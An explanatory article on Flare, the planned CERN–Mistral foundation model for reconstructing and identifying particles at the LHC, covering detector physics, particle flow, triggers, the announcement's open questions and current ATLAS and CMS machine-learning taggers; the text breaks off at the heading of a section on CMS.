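# Flare: the CERN and Mistral plan for one AI model to reconstruct and identify particles at the LHC

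## How does an LHC detector signal become a list of particles?

Flare is a planned AI model for particle physics. CERN, the European Laboratory for Particle Physics, and the French company Mistral want this single model to work out which particles caused the signals in a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a task now done by a chain of specialised algorithms.

The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around an underground ring and collides them inside its detectors. Two of the detectors, ATLAS and CMS, are general-purpose, and the collaborations of the same names used them to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. The protons travel in bunches, so dozens of pairs may collide each time two bunches cross. Physicists call everything a detector records from one crossing an event.

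A Higgs boson decays too quickly for any detector to record it directly. It most often decays into a bottom quark and its antiquark (both called "b quarks" here), and each of these quickly turns into a jet, a narrow spray of particles. The jet includes a b hadron, a composite particle that contains the b quark. The b hadron lives for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, which at these speeds takes it a few millimetres to a centimetre from the collision, according to *Identification of heavy-flavour jets with the CMS detector in pp collisions* (CMS Collaboration, 2017). To find the Higgs boson, physicists have to reconstruct the two jets from the detected particles, establish that both came from b quarks, and compute the mass of whatever produced the pair.

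### The layers of the detector

A general-purpose detector is a set of nested cylinders around the beam. The CMS Collaboration describes its detector in *Particle-flow reconstruction and global event description with the CMS detector* (2017). The innermost part of CMS is the tracker, which originally had 66 million silicon pixels and 9.6 million silicon strips. A charged particle leaves a small electrical signal, called a hit, in each sensor it crosses. A magnetic field of 3.8 tesla bends the particle's path, and the curvature gives its momentum and the sign of its charge.

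The electromagnetic calorimeter surrounds the tracker and is made of dense lead tungstate crystals 23 cm deep. An electron or photon that enters it sets off a shower of secondary particles, and physicists measure its energy from the light the shower produces. The hadron calorimeter, made of layers of brass and plastic scintillator, does the same for hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, such as pions, protons and neutrons. Muons pass through the tracker and both calorimeters and leave more hits in chambers set into the steel outside the magnet. Neutrinos escape undetected, so physicists infer them from an imbalance in the momentum of the other particles.

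| Particle | Tracker | Electromagnetic calorimeter | Hadron calorimeter | Muon chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Curved track | Shower, with energy matching the track's momentum | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| Photon | Nothing | Shower with no track | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| Charged hadron | Curved track | Often the start of a shower | Rest of the shower | Nothing, as a rule |
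| Neutral hadron | Nothing | Often the start of a shower | Rest of the shower, with no track | Nothing |
| Muon | Curved track | Little | Little | Second track |

Real events are more complicated because the tracker contains enough material for many particles to interact before they reach the calorimeter. Where the material is thickest, a photon has about an 85% chance of converting into an electron and a positron, and an electron is equally likely to radiate a photon. A hadron has about a 20% chance of striking a nucleus and breaking up into secondary particles.

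The layers also differ greatly in precision. For hadrons, CMS measured the relative uncertainty of the two calorimeters together as σ/E = 110%/√E ⊕ 9%, where E is the energy in GeV (a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV) and ⊕ means the square root of the sum of the two terms' squares. This gives about 26% for a 20 GeV hadron. The tracker measures the momentum of a charged hadron of the same energy to about 1%, and the crystals measure a photon's energy about as precisely. The hadron calorimeter also has coarser cells, each covering the area of about 25 crystals in the central region. But it is needed mainly for neutral hadrons, which hold on average only about 10% of a jet's energy, compared with 65% for charged particles and 25% for photons.

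### From hits to particles

Reconstruction is the process of turning these signals into particles with a position, momentum and energy. It starts with tracking. The software picks out a few hits in the inner layers that could lie on one trajectory. It then extends that trajectory outwards with a Kalman filter, which predicts where the next hit should be and corrects the path with each hit it finds. A final fit gives the particle's origin, direction and momentum.

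It is hard to decide how strict a track finder should be. The first CMS track finder required at least eight hits per track, and it found only 70–80% of charged pions above 1 GeV, compared with 99% of isolated muons. Loosening the requirements on both hits and momentum would have let in so many chance alignments that up to 80% of the tracks would have been false. CMS switched to running the finder in ten passes. The early passes find the easy tracks and remove their hits, which leaves fewer wrong combinations for the later, looser passes. One pass looks for tracks from b-hadron decays, and another works on the crowded cores of energetic jets. The new scheme recovered about half of the tracks above 1 GeV that the old one had missed, and it took half the computing time.

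The software next finds the vertices, the points from which several tracks emerge. CMS groups tracks by where they pass closest to the beam line and fits a position to each group. One of these is the primary vertex, the site of the collision of interest, which the software chooses using its particles' transverse momentum (their momentum perpendicular to the beam). The other groups are mostly pile-up, additional proton collisions in the same bunch crossing. CMS can locate a primary vertex with at least 50 tracks to about 20 micrometres in the directions perpendicular to the beam. It needs this precision to detect b hadrons. In the Higgs example, a few tracks in each jet miss the primary vertex and meet at a secondary vertex some millimetres away, a large distance compared with that uncertainty.

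The software also groups the calorimeter signals into clusters. It starts from cells with more energy than their neighbours and adds adjoining cells whose signals are clearly above the electronic noise. Where two showers overlap, it models each as a bell-shaped deposit of energy. It splits each cell's energy between the deposits in proportion to their expected contributions, uses the result to recompute their positions, and repeats both steps until the results stabilise.

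Tracks and clusters then have to come together. Experiments at hadron colliders traditionally measured each kind of object mainly with one part of the detector, so that a jet was simply an amount of calorimeter energy. The CMS method, particle flow, combines all the subdetectors into one list of particles for the event. It extends each track into the calorimeters and links it to any cluster it lands on. Within each group of linked elements it identifies the muons first, then the electrons and isolated photons, and takes their tracks and clusters out of the group. Hadrons and the remaining photons come last, and here the method rests on a comparison between the summed momentum of the tracks and the calibrated energy of the clusters they point to:

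- If the two agree, every track becomes a charged hadron and there is nothing else to find.
- If the calorimeter energy is too high by more than its uncertainty, the surplus becomes a photon or a neutral hadron.
- If the calorimeter energy is far too low, the software looks again for a muon it may have overlooked, and after that discards badly measured tracks.

A cluster with no track becomes a photon if it is in the crystals and a neutral hadron if it is behind them. The CMS paper works through a simulated jet of two charged pions, two photons and a neutral kaon. The algorithm identifies the pions and photons correctly, but the kaon leaves its energy in the crystals, so the algorithm lists it as a photon and calibrates its energy as a photon's. The rule misidentifies some particles, but it is still sensible because, on average, photons deposit about 25% of a jet's energy in the crystals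 and neutral hadrons only about 3%.

Once the list is complete, a clustering algorithm groups neighbouring particles into jets. A Higgs boson normally produces two jets. When its transverse momentum exceeds about 350 GeV, the two sprays of particles overlap so much that a single wide jet captures them better, as the CMS Collaboration (2026) found in *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger*.

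Particle identification means deciding what kind of particle, or what kind of jet, each object is. Physicists call this tagging when the object is a jet. A b tag uses the displaced tracks, the secondary vertex and its mass, and the electron or muon that appears in about a fifth of b jets. None of these is decisive. In simulated events, CMS found a secondary vertex in about 75% of b jets, but also in 37% of jets from charm quarks and 12% of those from lighter quarks and gluons.

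The last step is calibration. The raw momentum of a jet is on average within 5 to 10% of the true value, and CMS removes the difference with a correction derived from simulation. It then checks the result on real events in which a jet recoils against something better measured, such as a photon or a Z boson, and corrects any remaining difference. The mass of the Higgs candidate can then be calculated from m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ), where E₁ and E₂ are the jet energies and θ is the angle between them. This formula neglects the small masses of the jets themselves.

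### What one lost track does

Suppose that one of the two b jets has an energy of 100 GeV and contains a charged pion of 20 GeV, and that the software fails to find the pion's track. The pion may have struck a nucleus in the tracker, its hits may have merged with those of a neighbouring particle, or a sensor may have been dead. Muons rarely interact with the tracker material, so their tracks are easier to find. *CMS tracking performance in Run 2 and early Run 3* (2023) puts the efficiency for muon tracks at about 99.9%. The efficiency is lower for hadrons, especially those that start far from the beam. *From strange-quark tagging to fragmentation tagging with machine learning* (2024) models the future ATLAS tracker with an efficiency of about 95% for charged hadrons that start on the beam axis and 65% for those that start 38 cm away from it.

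The pion still reaches the calorimeters, where particle flow now reconstructs it as a neutral particle. Its energy uncertainty rises from about 0.2 GeV to about 5 GeV. Its direction is also wrong, because the software no longer accounts for the magnetic field bending its path. If the shower began in the crystals, as it does for about two thirds of hadrons, the software treats that part of the energy as a photon and applies the wrong calibration. An error of 5 GeV is 5% of this jet's energy, and since the mass depends on the square root of each jet's energy, it shifts the Higgs candidate's mass by about 2.5%, or 3 GeV out of 125. One such jet matters little, but CMS estimated that if a detector lost 20% of its tracks, the share of jet energy classed as neutral hadrons would rise from 10% to over 20%, and the energy and angular resolution of jets would worsen by about half.

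The damage to the b tag can be worse, because a secondary vertex needs at least two tracks. If the b hadron's decay left only two good tracks and the pion's was one of them, the vertex can't be reconstructed, which removes some of the best evidence that this was a b jet. If there were three, the vertex can still be reconstructed, but its mass is lower and the jet looks more like a charm jet. *Precision Electroweak Measurements on the Z Resonance*, which uses data from earlier electron–positron colliders, also notes that tagging efficiency depends directly on the number of charged tracks from the decay. CMS saw the effect on a large scale in 2016, when the strip tracker's readout electronics saturated at high rates, degrading both tracking and b tagging until engineers fixed the fault.

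Later steps in the chain can correct some earlier errors. One is the renewed search for muons. Another, at the end of particle flow, re-examines energetic particles that would leave a large momentum imbalance in the event if they were misreconstructed. But the tagging algorithms start from reconstructed tracks, so they don't receive hits that never became part of a track.

### Simulation and where labels come from

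Physicists can't look up what really happened in a recorded collision, so they rely heavily on simulations. They produce these simulations, also called Monte Carlo because they use random numbers, in three stages.

First, an event generator draws a collision at random according to the probabilities that theory predicts. It might produce a Higgs boson, let it decay to b quarks, and follow the quarks as they radiate and turn into hadrons. CMS uses programs such as POWHEG and MadGraph for the initial process and PYTHIA for what follows. A second program, GEANT4, tracks every resulting particle through a detailed model of the detector and computes the signals it would leave. At this stage CMS also overlays other simulated collisions to imitate pile-up. Finally, the simulated signals go through the same reconstruction as real ones.

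Simulation output looks like real data, but the true particles are known, so it can supply labels, the correct answers that a machine-learning algorithm learns from. Labelling a jet takes some care because jets are formed by clustering, and the generator has no record of them. CMS adds the generated b and c hadrons to the particles it clusters, with their momenta scaled down to nearly zero so that they do not disturb the result, and checks which jet each hadron ends up in. A jet that contains a b hadron counts as a b jet, one with a c hadron and no b hadron as a c jet, and any other as light.

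The ordinary chain also uses simulation. CMS derives its corrections for photon and hadron energies from large samples of simulated single particles. However, both the generator and the detector model are imperfect. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) reports that the variables used by the ATLAS tagger have different distributions in real and simulated events. Correcting each variable separately is impractical, so ATLAS measures the tagger's efficiency on real collisions and applies the ratio of measured to simulated efficiency to the simulation as a scale factor.

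### The trigger

Most collisions are never fully reconstructed. Bunches of particles can cross 40 million times a second, and in the LHC's latest run, from 2022 to 2026, they crossed about 30 million times a second, far too often to store everything. A real-time system called the trigger selects which events to keep, and the rest are permanently lost.

The CMS trigger works in two stages. Custom electronics take about 4 microseconds to evaluate each crossing from coarse calorimeter and muon information, and pass on at most 110,000 events a second. A farm of commercial processors then runs a faster version of the reconstruction software, leaving computationally demanding steps such as particle flow and jet tagging until less demanding ones have reduced the number of events. In a typical period of 2024, CMS kept about 7,000 events a second for physics analysis, or roughly one crossing in 4,000.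 *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (2026) describes how CMS can record more events by "parking" additional ones and by "scouting", which means storing only the jets and leptons that the trigger reconstructed.

A Higgs boson that decays to b quarks is hard for the trigger to select because it provides no energetic electron or muon to select on, and ordinary collisions produce jets in enormous numbers. The fast electronics have no track information, so b tagging has to wait for the processor farm, which has little time for tracking. In 2024 one CMS trigger for pairs of Higgs bosons accepted events with four jets, two of them b-tagged, at 170 a second. A track lost in the trigger can cause the whole event to be rejected, while a track lost in later reconstruction would only make a mass measurement less precise. After problems with its pixel detector, CMS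 added a tracking pass to the trigger in 2024 for regions with many inactive modules.

### What changes at the High-Luminosity LHC

The LHC is not running. Its last protons circulated on 27 June 2026, and two days later CERN announced the start of Long Shutdown 3, during which it is replacing 1.2 km of the accelerator. In *The road to HiLumi*, CERN expects the work to last up to four years. The upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC (HL-LHC), should start in 2030.

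ATLAS and CMS will then face between 140 and 200 proton collisions in every bunch crossing, compared with around 60 in the last run, and more than five billion a second in all. When CMS published its particle-flow method in 2017, it had confirmed the method's performance on data with an average of up to 20 pile-up collisions. Each additional collision adds hits, which makes it easier to connect the wrong ones, and puts stray energy into jets. The software can remove a charged particle if its track leads back to a different collision, but photons and neutral hadrons leave no track, so the software has to estimate their share of the contamination.

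New hardware will make some of this work easier. ATLAS (2026) is installing an all-silicon tracker with 5 billion readout channels and a timing detector precise to 30–50 trillionths of a second, which can separate collisions that overlap in space but happened at slightly different times. Its new trigger will pass a million events a second to a processor farm and keep 10,000 of them. But better detectors also produce more signals per event, all of which the reconstruction software has to process.

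### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A neural-network b tagger takes the properties of a jet and returns the probability that it came from a b quark. The one CMS used in its trigger until 2018 had four layers of about 100 units each, which is tiny by current standards.

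A token is one unit of a model's input. In a language model it is a word or part of a word, and in particle physics it can be a track, an energy deposit or a reconstructed particle. A transformer is a neural network that uses an operation called attention to compare every token with every other and compute how much each should contribute to the others' updated descriptions. Two tracks from the same b-hadron decay, for example, can reinforce each other. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so ten tracks need a hundred comparisons and a thousand need a million.

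Pretraining is a long, general first training on a large body of data. The task need not be useful in itself. A common one is to predict hidden tokens from the rest, which requires no labels. Fine-tuning is a shorter training that then adapts the model to one job, often with a small task-specific network attached to its output and far fewer labelled examples.

A foundation model is a model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Moneta (2026), a CERN physicist, says in the lecture *Foundation Models for High Energy Physics* that each task at the LHC now has its own separately trained model, and argues that this approach will not scale to the HL-LHC. Moneta says a foundation model should be pretrained on a large dataset, transfer what it has learned to other tasks, and perform better than a model trained from scratch for the same task, especially where labelled data are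 scarce.

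## What did CERN and Mistral announce?

On 15 October 2026 CERN and Mistral announced that they want to build a foundation model for LHC collisions. Mistral develops large language models and publishes the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them for anyone to download. The two organisations have signed a statement of intent to set up a long-term partnership. Such statements are normally not binding. The main sources on the project are still CERN's short announcement and an article published about six weeks later in the magazine *Physics Today*.

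### The planned model

The partners want to develop a "single pretrained Large Physics Model" and train it on billions of simulated proton collisions. CERN lists four tasks for it:

- reconstructing collisions
- identifying particles
- flagging unexpected signals, which might come from particles or forces that physicists don't yet know about
- evaluating designs for future detectors

Detector design is the least obvious of these uses. Designers need reconstruction software before a detector is built because they have to estimate how well physicists could reconstruct collisions with it.

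CERN argues that machine learning has so far improved individual steps of the chain, whereas a foundation model could learn across all of them. This might help in cases like the lost pion track in the Higgs example, because a model that started from hits could in principle still use the hits the pion left. CERN has not said whether the planned model would start from hits.

CERN did not use the name Flare in its announcement. An early use appears in a Russian-language news report published three days later, NEWSru.co.il's *CERN и Mistral разрабатывают специальную модель ИИ для изучения элементарных частиц* (2026), which gives no origin for it. Duncombe (2026) writes the name in capitals in the *Physics Today* article *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*.

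The partners left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the plan. They disclosed no timeline or budget, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). They also did not say:

- what kind of neural network they will use, or what will count as a token
- how much computing the training will take, and who will provide it
- which detector they will simulate (ATLAS and CMS differ in their layers and cell sizes, so identical particles leave different signals in each)
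- whether they will also train on real collisions, of which CERN has stored about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, of data
- who will be able to use the model, and on what terms
- which tests it will have to pass before an experiment relies on it

Neither partner has promised to publish the weights, the code or the training data. Enrica Porcari, CERN's Chief Information Officer, said that the partners want to advance AI capabilities that "can serve the whole physics community and be shared". That could mean open weights, which would fit Mistral's usual practice, or access through a service that CERN runs.

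As of early December 2026, neither CERN nor Mistral appears to have published anything more about Flare. CERN has promised a separate roadmap for its AI work in general, but in June 2026 the web page for its *AI Implementation Plan* still showed only "Coming soon".

### Jets first, whole collisions later

Maurizio Pierini, CERN's AI lead, told Duncombe that the team would begin with a jet-level model, whose input is a single jet, and then try to extend it to everything the detector records in an event. He said an event-level model could provide a representation of each collision that would be "the starting point of every analysis". He also described Flare as a "high-risk, high-gain" project that needs a big investment and might not work.

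The team would need an event-level model to reconstruct collisions, the task that CERN put first on its list. The jet-level models that physicists already have normally take in particles that other software has reconstructed. If Flare worked only on jets, it would be a larger version of those models. It could improve jet tagging, but it would leave tracking, clustering and particle flow as they are.

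Pierini described Flare's scale in two ways, both ambiguous. One was that its complexity should match that of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Pierini probably meant a similar number, but Duncombe reports no parameter count for Flare.

The other is that Flare will have between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, depending on the algorithm. A model does not contain tokens, so this most likely refers to the training data. The algorithm would matter because a collision yields far more tokens if each hit counts as one than if each reconstructed particle does. The range also fits CERN's "billions" of collisions. If there were two billion, each would supply between 500 and 5,000 tokens. A CMS event from the last run has around 5,000 tracks and clusters, according to a proposal on machine-learned particle flow at CERN's *AI RCS Strategy Workshop*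 in September 2025. A single jet usually has only tens of particles, so Pierini was probably describing the event-level model. It is unclear whether the figure includes repeated passes over the same collisions.

Duncombe also writes that the model could work across experiments, though CERN did not say this in its announcement. Working across experiments would be difficult because the model would have to handle detectors of different designs.

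### Would Flare replace the existing software?

Accounts of the plan differ on how far the model would replace existing algorithms. Reuters first reported that the partners wanted it "to replace the specialised algorithms" that now reconstruct and identify particles. In a longer version later that day, Reuters changed this to "some specialised algorithms". CERN wrote that foundation models could "build on these advances", meaning the machine learning that experiments already use, and did not mention replacing anything.

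CERN's wording allows for a much more modest outcome, in which an experiment uses Flare for a few tasks and keeps the rest of its software. But replacing existing software would be consistent with CERN's general policy. In its *Strategic Framework for Artificial Intelligence at CERN*, which covers 2026 to 2030, CERN writes that it expects progress in AI to "replace, simplify, or retire existing approaches where appropriate", so that new tools do not simply add to the workload.

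Even if Flare works, its developers will still have to persuade the experiments to adopt it, because the decision is not CERN's alone. ATLAS and CMS are international collaborations with their own reconstruction software, and CERN named neither as a party to the statement of intent. Under CERN's AI strategy, management sets common priorities and provides shared infrastructure, while the experiments and departments remain responsible for their scientific direction and how they use AI.

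CERN also calls the planned model "the first foundation model for collider physics", which is true only in a narrow sense. Duncombe names three existing models for jets, OmniLearn, HEP-JEPA and OmniJet-α, and other groups have trained smaller models on whole events. Flare could still be the first to cover everything from detector signals to analysis, or the first on this scale. Sascha Caron, a physicist at Radboud University and the Dutch institute Nikhef, told Duncombe that CERN could build one of the biggest scientific AI models at present. Caron is a member of ATLAS but is not directly involved with Flare.

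### Two meanings of "Large Physics Model"

Caron's own institute, Nikhef, describes the project quite differently. Its *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, published the day after the announcement, compares a Large Physics Model to ChatGPT. Nikhef writes that developers would feed such a model measurements, analyses, publications and theory, and that it would help answer questions about physics. Barman and colleagues had used the term in this broader sense in a 2025 paper, *Large Physics Models*.

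A physicist would use a model of this kind much like a chatbot, perhaps to compare a theory with published results. The model CERN describes would reconstruct particles from detector signals as part of physicists' data-processing software. A language model could eventually use Flare to analyse collisions, but the two need different training data and tests. CERN mentions only simulated collisions as training data, so Nikhef was probably explaining the general term rather than reporting another part of the plan.

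In slides for a meeting in Copenhagen, Caron (2025) suggested that physicists might need better ideas as well as more data, and asked whether AI would help to generate, test or organise those ideas. In a keynote in Dublin on 16 October 2026, at the summit where CERN and Mistral had announced their partnership, Caron spoke of automating the entire analysis chain in a single process. Nikhef reports that Caron also called for Europe to invest quickly and heavily in its own AI infrastructure.

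### Earlier proposals at CERN

Physicists at CERN were already using the term for detector data a year before the announcement. In September 2025 CERN's research and computing sector held a workshop to collect ideas for AI projects, with five minutes for each speaker. Wuchterl (2025), in *Large Physics Model*, proposed a foundation model for CMS that would work at three levels:

- At the jet level, an algorithm would discover patterns in unlabelled data, and physicists would then fine-tune it for particular tasks.
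- At the event level, a model would start from local clusters of detector signals, carry out particle flow, and serve as the basis for a set of more specialised algorithms.
- At the analysis level, a model would start from the reconstructed objects and help physicists select events or work out which objects came from the same decay.

Wuchterl estimated that the work would take three years and asked for three doctoral students and two fellows, since it had no staff. The request also included 10 to 100 high-end graphics processors for at least six months of training a year. In a separate proposal at the same workshop, Wuchterl suggested scaling up the neural networks that CMS uses for reconstruction to as many as a billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

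In the next talk, *Federated learning for cross-experiment foundation models*, Pierini (2025) proposed training a model on raw detector inputs, without labels, so that it would learn to represent the whole event. The main idea was to do this for several experiments at once through federated learning, in which each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting updates. The model would convert each detector's signals into a common form. Pierini hoped that what the model learned from CMS could improve reconstruction in ATLAS, and vice versa, and that physicists could later transfer it to future colliders. Pierini asked for two doctoral students and a large cluster of processors.

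Like Wuchterl's project, Flare covers jets and events, and if it works across experiments, it will share Pierini's aim. But no public source says that either proposal became Flare. An important difference is that CERN and Mistral plan to train on simulation, while Wuchterl wanted unlabelled data for the jet model because simulated jets differ from real ones and a model trained on them can inherit the errors.

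### Why CERN wanted a partner

CERN could hardly have paid for a model of this size from its own AI budget. *Towards a CERN AI Strategy*, Pierini's slides for a workshop in May 2026, describes a plan with eight areas of work, including "Particle Flow & Foundation Models". The planners had asked for about 8 million Swiss francs a year for five years to cover staff, licences and infrastructure, and hoped to receive about half. That money would have to support AI across the laboratory.

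Pierini listed large-scale training of custom foundation models as one of the activities beyond this plan. The Chief Information Officer's team was seeking money for them from the European Commission and from foundations. It was also trying to build collaborations with "major AI players", and hoped that CERN's "brand attractiveness" would help. The agreement with Mistral followed five months later. Pierini's slides do not mention the company, but the agreement is the kind of collaboration that CERN was seeking.

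The partnership also fits CERN's AI strategy, although CERN mentions neither Mistral nor a Large Physics Model in it. CERN intends to develop its own AI only where existing products do not meet its needs, and to rely on purchases and partners for advanced computing hardware. It encourages "high-risk, high-reward" research and accepts that some projects will fail, as long as the failures do not damage safety or scientific integrity. For scientific uses, it requires developers to validate their models and understand the uncertainties, which will take substantial work for a model meant to do so many things.

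CERN also had political reasons to choose a European company. It is a largely European organisation, and its strategy favours partnerships that strengthen its member states' competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Pierini told Duncombe that Mistral is "the only company at this level that you have in Europe". Mistral employee Joffrey Thomas had made a similar case at CERN a year earlier in a talk on open-source models and AI sovereignty, *Building a sovereign system with Mistral AI* (Thomas, 2025). The talk is evidence of earlier contact, but not of discussions about a joint model.

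### Mistral's physics team

Mistral acquired much of its physics expertise only months before the announcement. In May 2026 it agreed to buy Emmi AI, a company in Linz, Austria, that builds AI models for industrial engineering. More than 30 researchers and engineers were to move to Mistral, according to Emmi AI (2026). One of them was Johannes Brandstetter, Emmi's co-founder and chief scientist. He is now Mistral's Vice-President of AI for Engineering and spoke for the company in CERN's announcement.

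Mistral bought Emmi mainly to win industrial customers. Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026) presents the purchase as a way to win business from makers of aircraft, cars and semiconductors, although it also mentions "advancing our understanding of fundamental physics" as a benefit for the company's research. Mistral has not said what it expects to gain from CERN. Brandstetter spoke only of exploring what large AI models can bring to particle physics, and of the potential for discoveries. The data is probably one attraction, because simulation supplies enormous numbers of labelled collisions, which makes CERN an unusually good place to test whether a model improves as it grows. The association with CERN may also help Mistral sell its engineering models.

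The team's experience is relevant to Flare, but it comes from a different kind of problem. Mistral AI's *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026) explains that its engineering models learn from the output of conventional simulation programs. An engineer gives the model an object's shape and the conditions around it, and within seconds the model predicts a quantity such as airflow or temperature at every point. Reconstruction runs in the opposite direction, from the signals in a detector back to the particles that caused them. Different sets of particles can produce nearly the same signals, so there may be no single right answer to recover. Mistral also stresses that its physics AI is "not an LLM trained on simulation data", because the architecture, training and evaluation all differ from those of a language model. If the team takes the same view of collisions, Flare may have little in common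 with GPT-3 besides its size.

Mistral has since presented its first physics foundation model, which predicts how a car deforms in a frontal crash. *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)* describes a transformer trained on 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles. The transformer condenses a vehicle model with millions of points into a few thousand tokens, about the number of tracks and clusters in a CMS event. Mistral reports that a single pretrained model could generalise across vehicles, and that it did so better with more data and more parameters. To adapt to a finer level of detail than any in its pretraining data, the model needed 18 times less data than one trained from scratch.

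Flare would need these properties, and the result is encouraging evidence that Mistral's team can build a model that has them. But the largest version of Crashtral has 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and Mistral trained it on tens of thousands of simulations rather than billions.

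## How do the experiments identify particles with machine learning today?

ATLAS and CMS already use machine learning to identify particles and jets, and Flare would have to match or beat these specialised tools. Simpler versions helped physicists discover the Higgs boson in 2012. CMS, for example, used boosted decision trees to select pairs of photons that might have come from a Higgs boson. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests, such as whether a shower in the calorimeter is narrower than a certain width. Boosting combines many small trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

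A decision tree needs a fixed list of inputs, so physicists had to summarise each jet in a few quantities, such as the mass of its secondary vertex. Newer neural networks can take any number of particles directly as input. According to the thesis *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), both experiments became roughly ten times better at rejecting light jets as they moved from decision trees and early deep learning to transformers.

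### Efficiency and rejection

Physicists judge a b tagger by its efficiency and its background rejection. Efficiency is the fraction of b jets it tags. Background rejection is 1 divided by the mistag rate, the fraction of other jets it tags by mistake. A rejection of 100 against light jets means the tagger mistags one light jet in 100.

A stricter tagger has a higher rejection but a lower efficiency, so comparisons only make sense at a fixed efficiency. ATLAS most often uses 70%. Its tagger gives each jet a probability of being a b jet, a c jet, a light jet or the product of a tau lepton, and ATLAS combines these into one score:

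D_b = log [ p_b / (f_c p_c + f_τ p_τ + (1 − f_c − f_τ) p_light) ]

The constants f_c and f_τ set how much a resemblance to c jets and taus lowers a jet's score. ATLAS chose 0.2 for f_c and 0.05 for f_τ in its current tagger. A jet counts as a b jet if its score is above a threshold, which ATLAS sets so that 70% of the b jets in simulated top-quark events pass.

CMS's ParticleNet tagger identifies fewer b jets when it is set to reject more light jets. *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports that it tags about 92% of b jets at a light-jet rejection of 10, 83% at 100, and 70% at 1,000.

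A better tagger would help, for example, a search that needs two b jets and starts with 1,000 signal events. At 70% efficiency per jet, 0.7 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 490 of them survive. The table shows how doubling the rejection from 100 to 200 changes an invented but plausible mix of background events.

| Jets in the background event | Before tagging | Left at rejection 100 | Left at rejection 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
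| Two light jets | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| One b jet, one light jet | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| Two b jets | 10,000 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Total | 101,010,000 | 21,900 | 10,900 |

The background halves and the signal stays the same. A search's sensitivity is roughly measured by the number of signal events divided by the square root of the number of background events. By this measure, sensitivity rises from 3.3 to 4.7, or about 40%. The experiment would otherwise need twice as much data for the same improvement. Qu, Li and Qian (2022), in *Particle Transformer for Jet Tagging*, give the same figure as a rule of thumb.

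The benefit depends on what the background contains, though. Doubling the rejection would cut the background to a quarter and double the sensitivity if every background event had two light jets, but it would change neither if every event had two real b jets. In the example, a second doubling, to 400, would add only another 22%, because most of the remaining background would then be real b jets.

### ATLAS: from hand-built taggers to GN2

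ATLAS used to tag jets in two stages. Several algorithms first looked for different signs of a b hadron. Some examined how far each track passed from the primary vertex, and another, SV1, tried to reconstruct a secondary vertex. A neural network then combined their outputs. The last tagger of this type, DL1d, had 44 inputs and eight layers. Physicists had to design and tune the first-stage algorithms by hand, and the network could not recover any information that those algorithms had discarded.

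The current tagger, GN2, is a single transformer that works directly on the tracks. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* describes how it processes a jet:

1. It takes up to 40 tracks, each with its direction, its distance from the primary vertex and other measured properties, and adds the jet's own properties to each one.
2. A small network turns each track into a list of 256 numbers.
3. Four transformer layers update these lists. Each layer has eight "heads", which are separate attention operations that run in parallel.
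4. A weighted sum merges the tracks into one description of the jet, and another small network turns this into the four probabilities.

ATLAS also trains GN2 on two auxiliary tasks, for which simulation provides the answers. The network classifies each track by its origin, choosing from seven categories such as pile-up, the primary collision or the decay of a b hadron. It also predicts whether each pair of tracks came from the same vertex. The training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on these two tasks and the main one, so the network learns some of what the hand-built algorithms used to supply.

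These tasks make GN2 a better tagger. When ATLAS removed both, the rejection of c jets and light jets fell by up to 30%. Removing only one made little difference, which suggests that the network learns much the same information from each. The tasks also let physicists check GN2's work. GN2 correctly identifies 84% of the tracks from b hadrons, including those from the c hadrons that b hadrons decay into. It also finds secondary vertices more often than SV1 at every distance from the collision. The masses of these vertices agree well with the true ones, although ATLAS never trained the network to reproduce them.

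In real collisions, at 70% b-jet efficiency, GN2 rejects c jets 3.5 times better than DL1d and light jets 1.8 times better. ATLAS obtained these figures by correcting the simulated performance with scale factors. GN2 is less effective for energetic jets, partly because their tracks are so close together that the tracking software has difficulty separating them. In a simulated sample of jets above 250 GeV, the threshold that normally gives 70% efficiency tags only 30% of b jets, though GN2 still rejects light jets about four times better than DL1d.

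GN2 is small and takes little computing to train. It has about 2.3 million parameters, and ATLAS trained it on roughly 260 million simulated jets in about 300 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. ATLAS trains four copies on overlapping parts of its simulation, so that it can tag each simulated jet with a copy that wasn't trained on that jet. As of July 2026, GN2 was still the tagger ATLAS used to analyse data from the last run, according to *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026).

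ATLAS has developed a successor to GN2, called GN3, which adds neutral particles and looser track selections to the input but keeps a four-layer transformer at its core. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that in simulated top-quark events GN3 rejects c jets about 1.8 times better than GN2 and light jets about 2.3 times better, but still classes it as research and development for the HL-LHC. GN3 can also identify jets from strange quarks and gluons, and a related training task makes it possible to separate b quarks from their antiquarks.

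Physicists can also use a better tagger to keep more signal at the same level of background. Froch (2026) reports in *Multi-task, Multi-modal Transformers for Jet Flavour Tagging in ATLAS* that GN3 raises b-jet efficiency by 5.2 percentage points. If efficiency rose from 70% to 75.2%, a search that requires two b jets would keep 15% more signal, and a search for pairs of Higgs bosons that requires four would keep 33% more.

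### CMS: from summary variables to particle clouds

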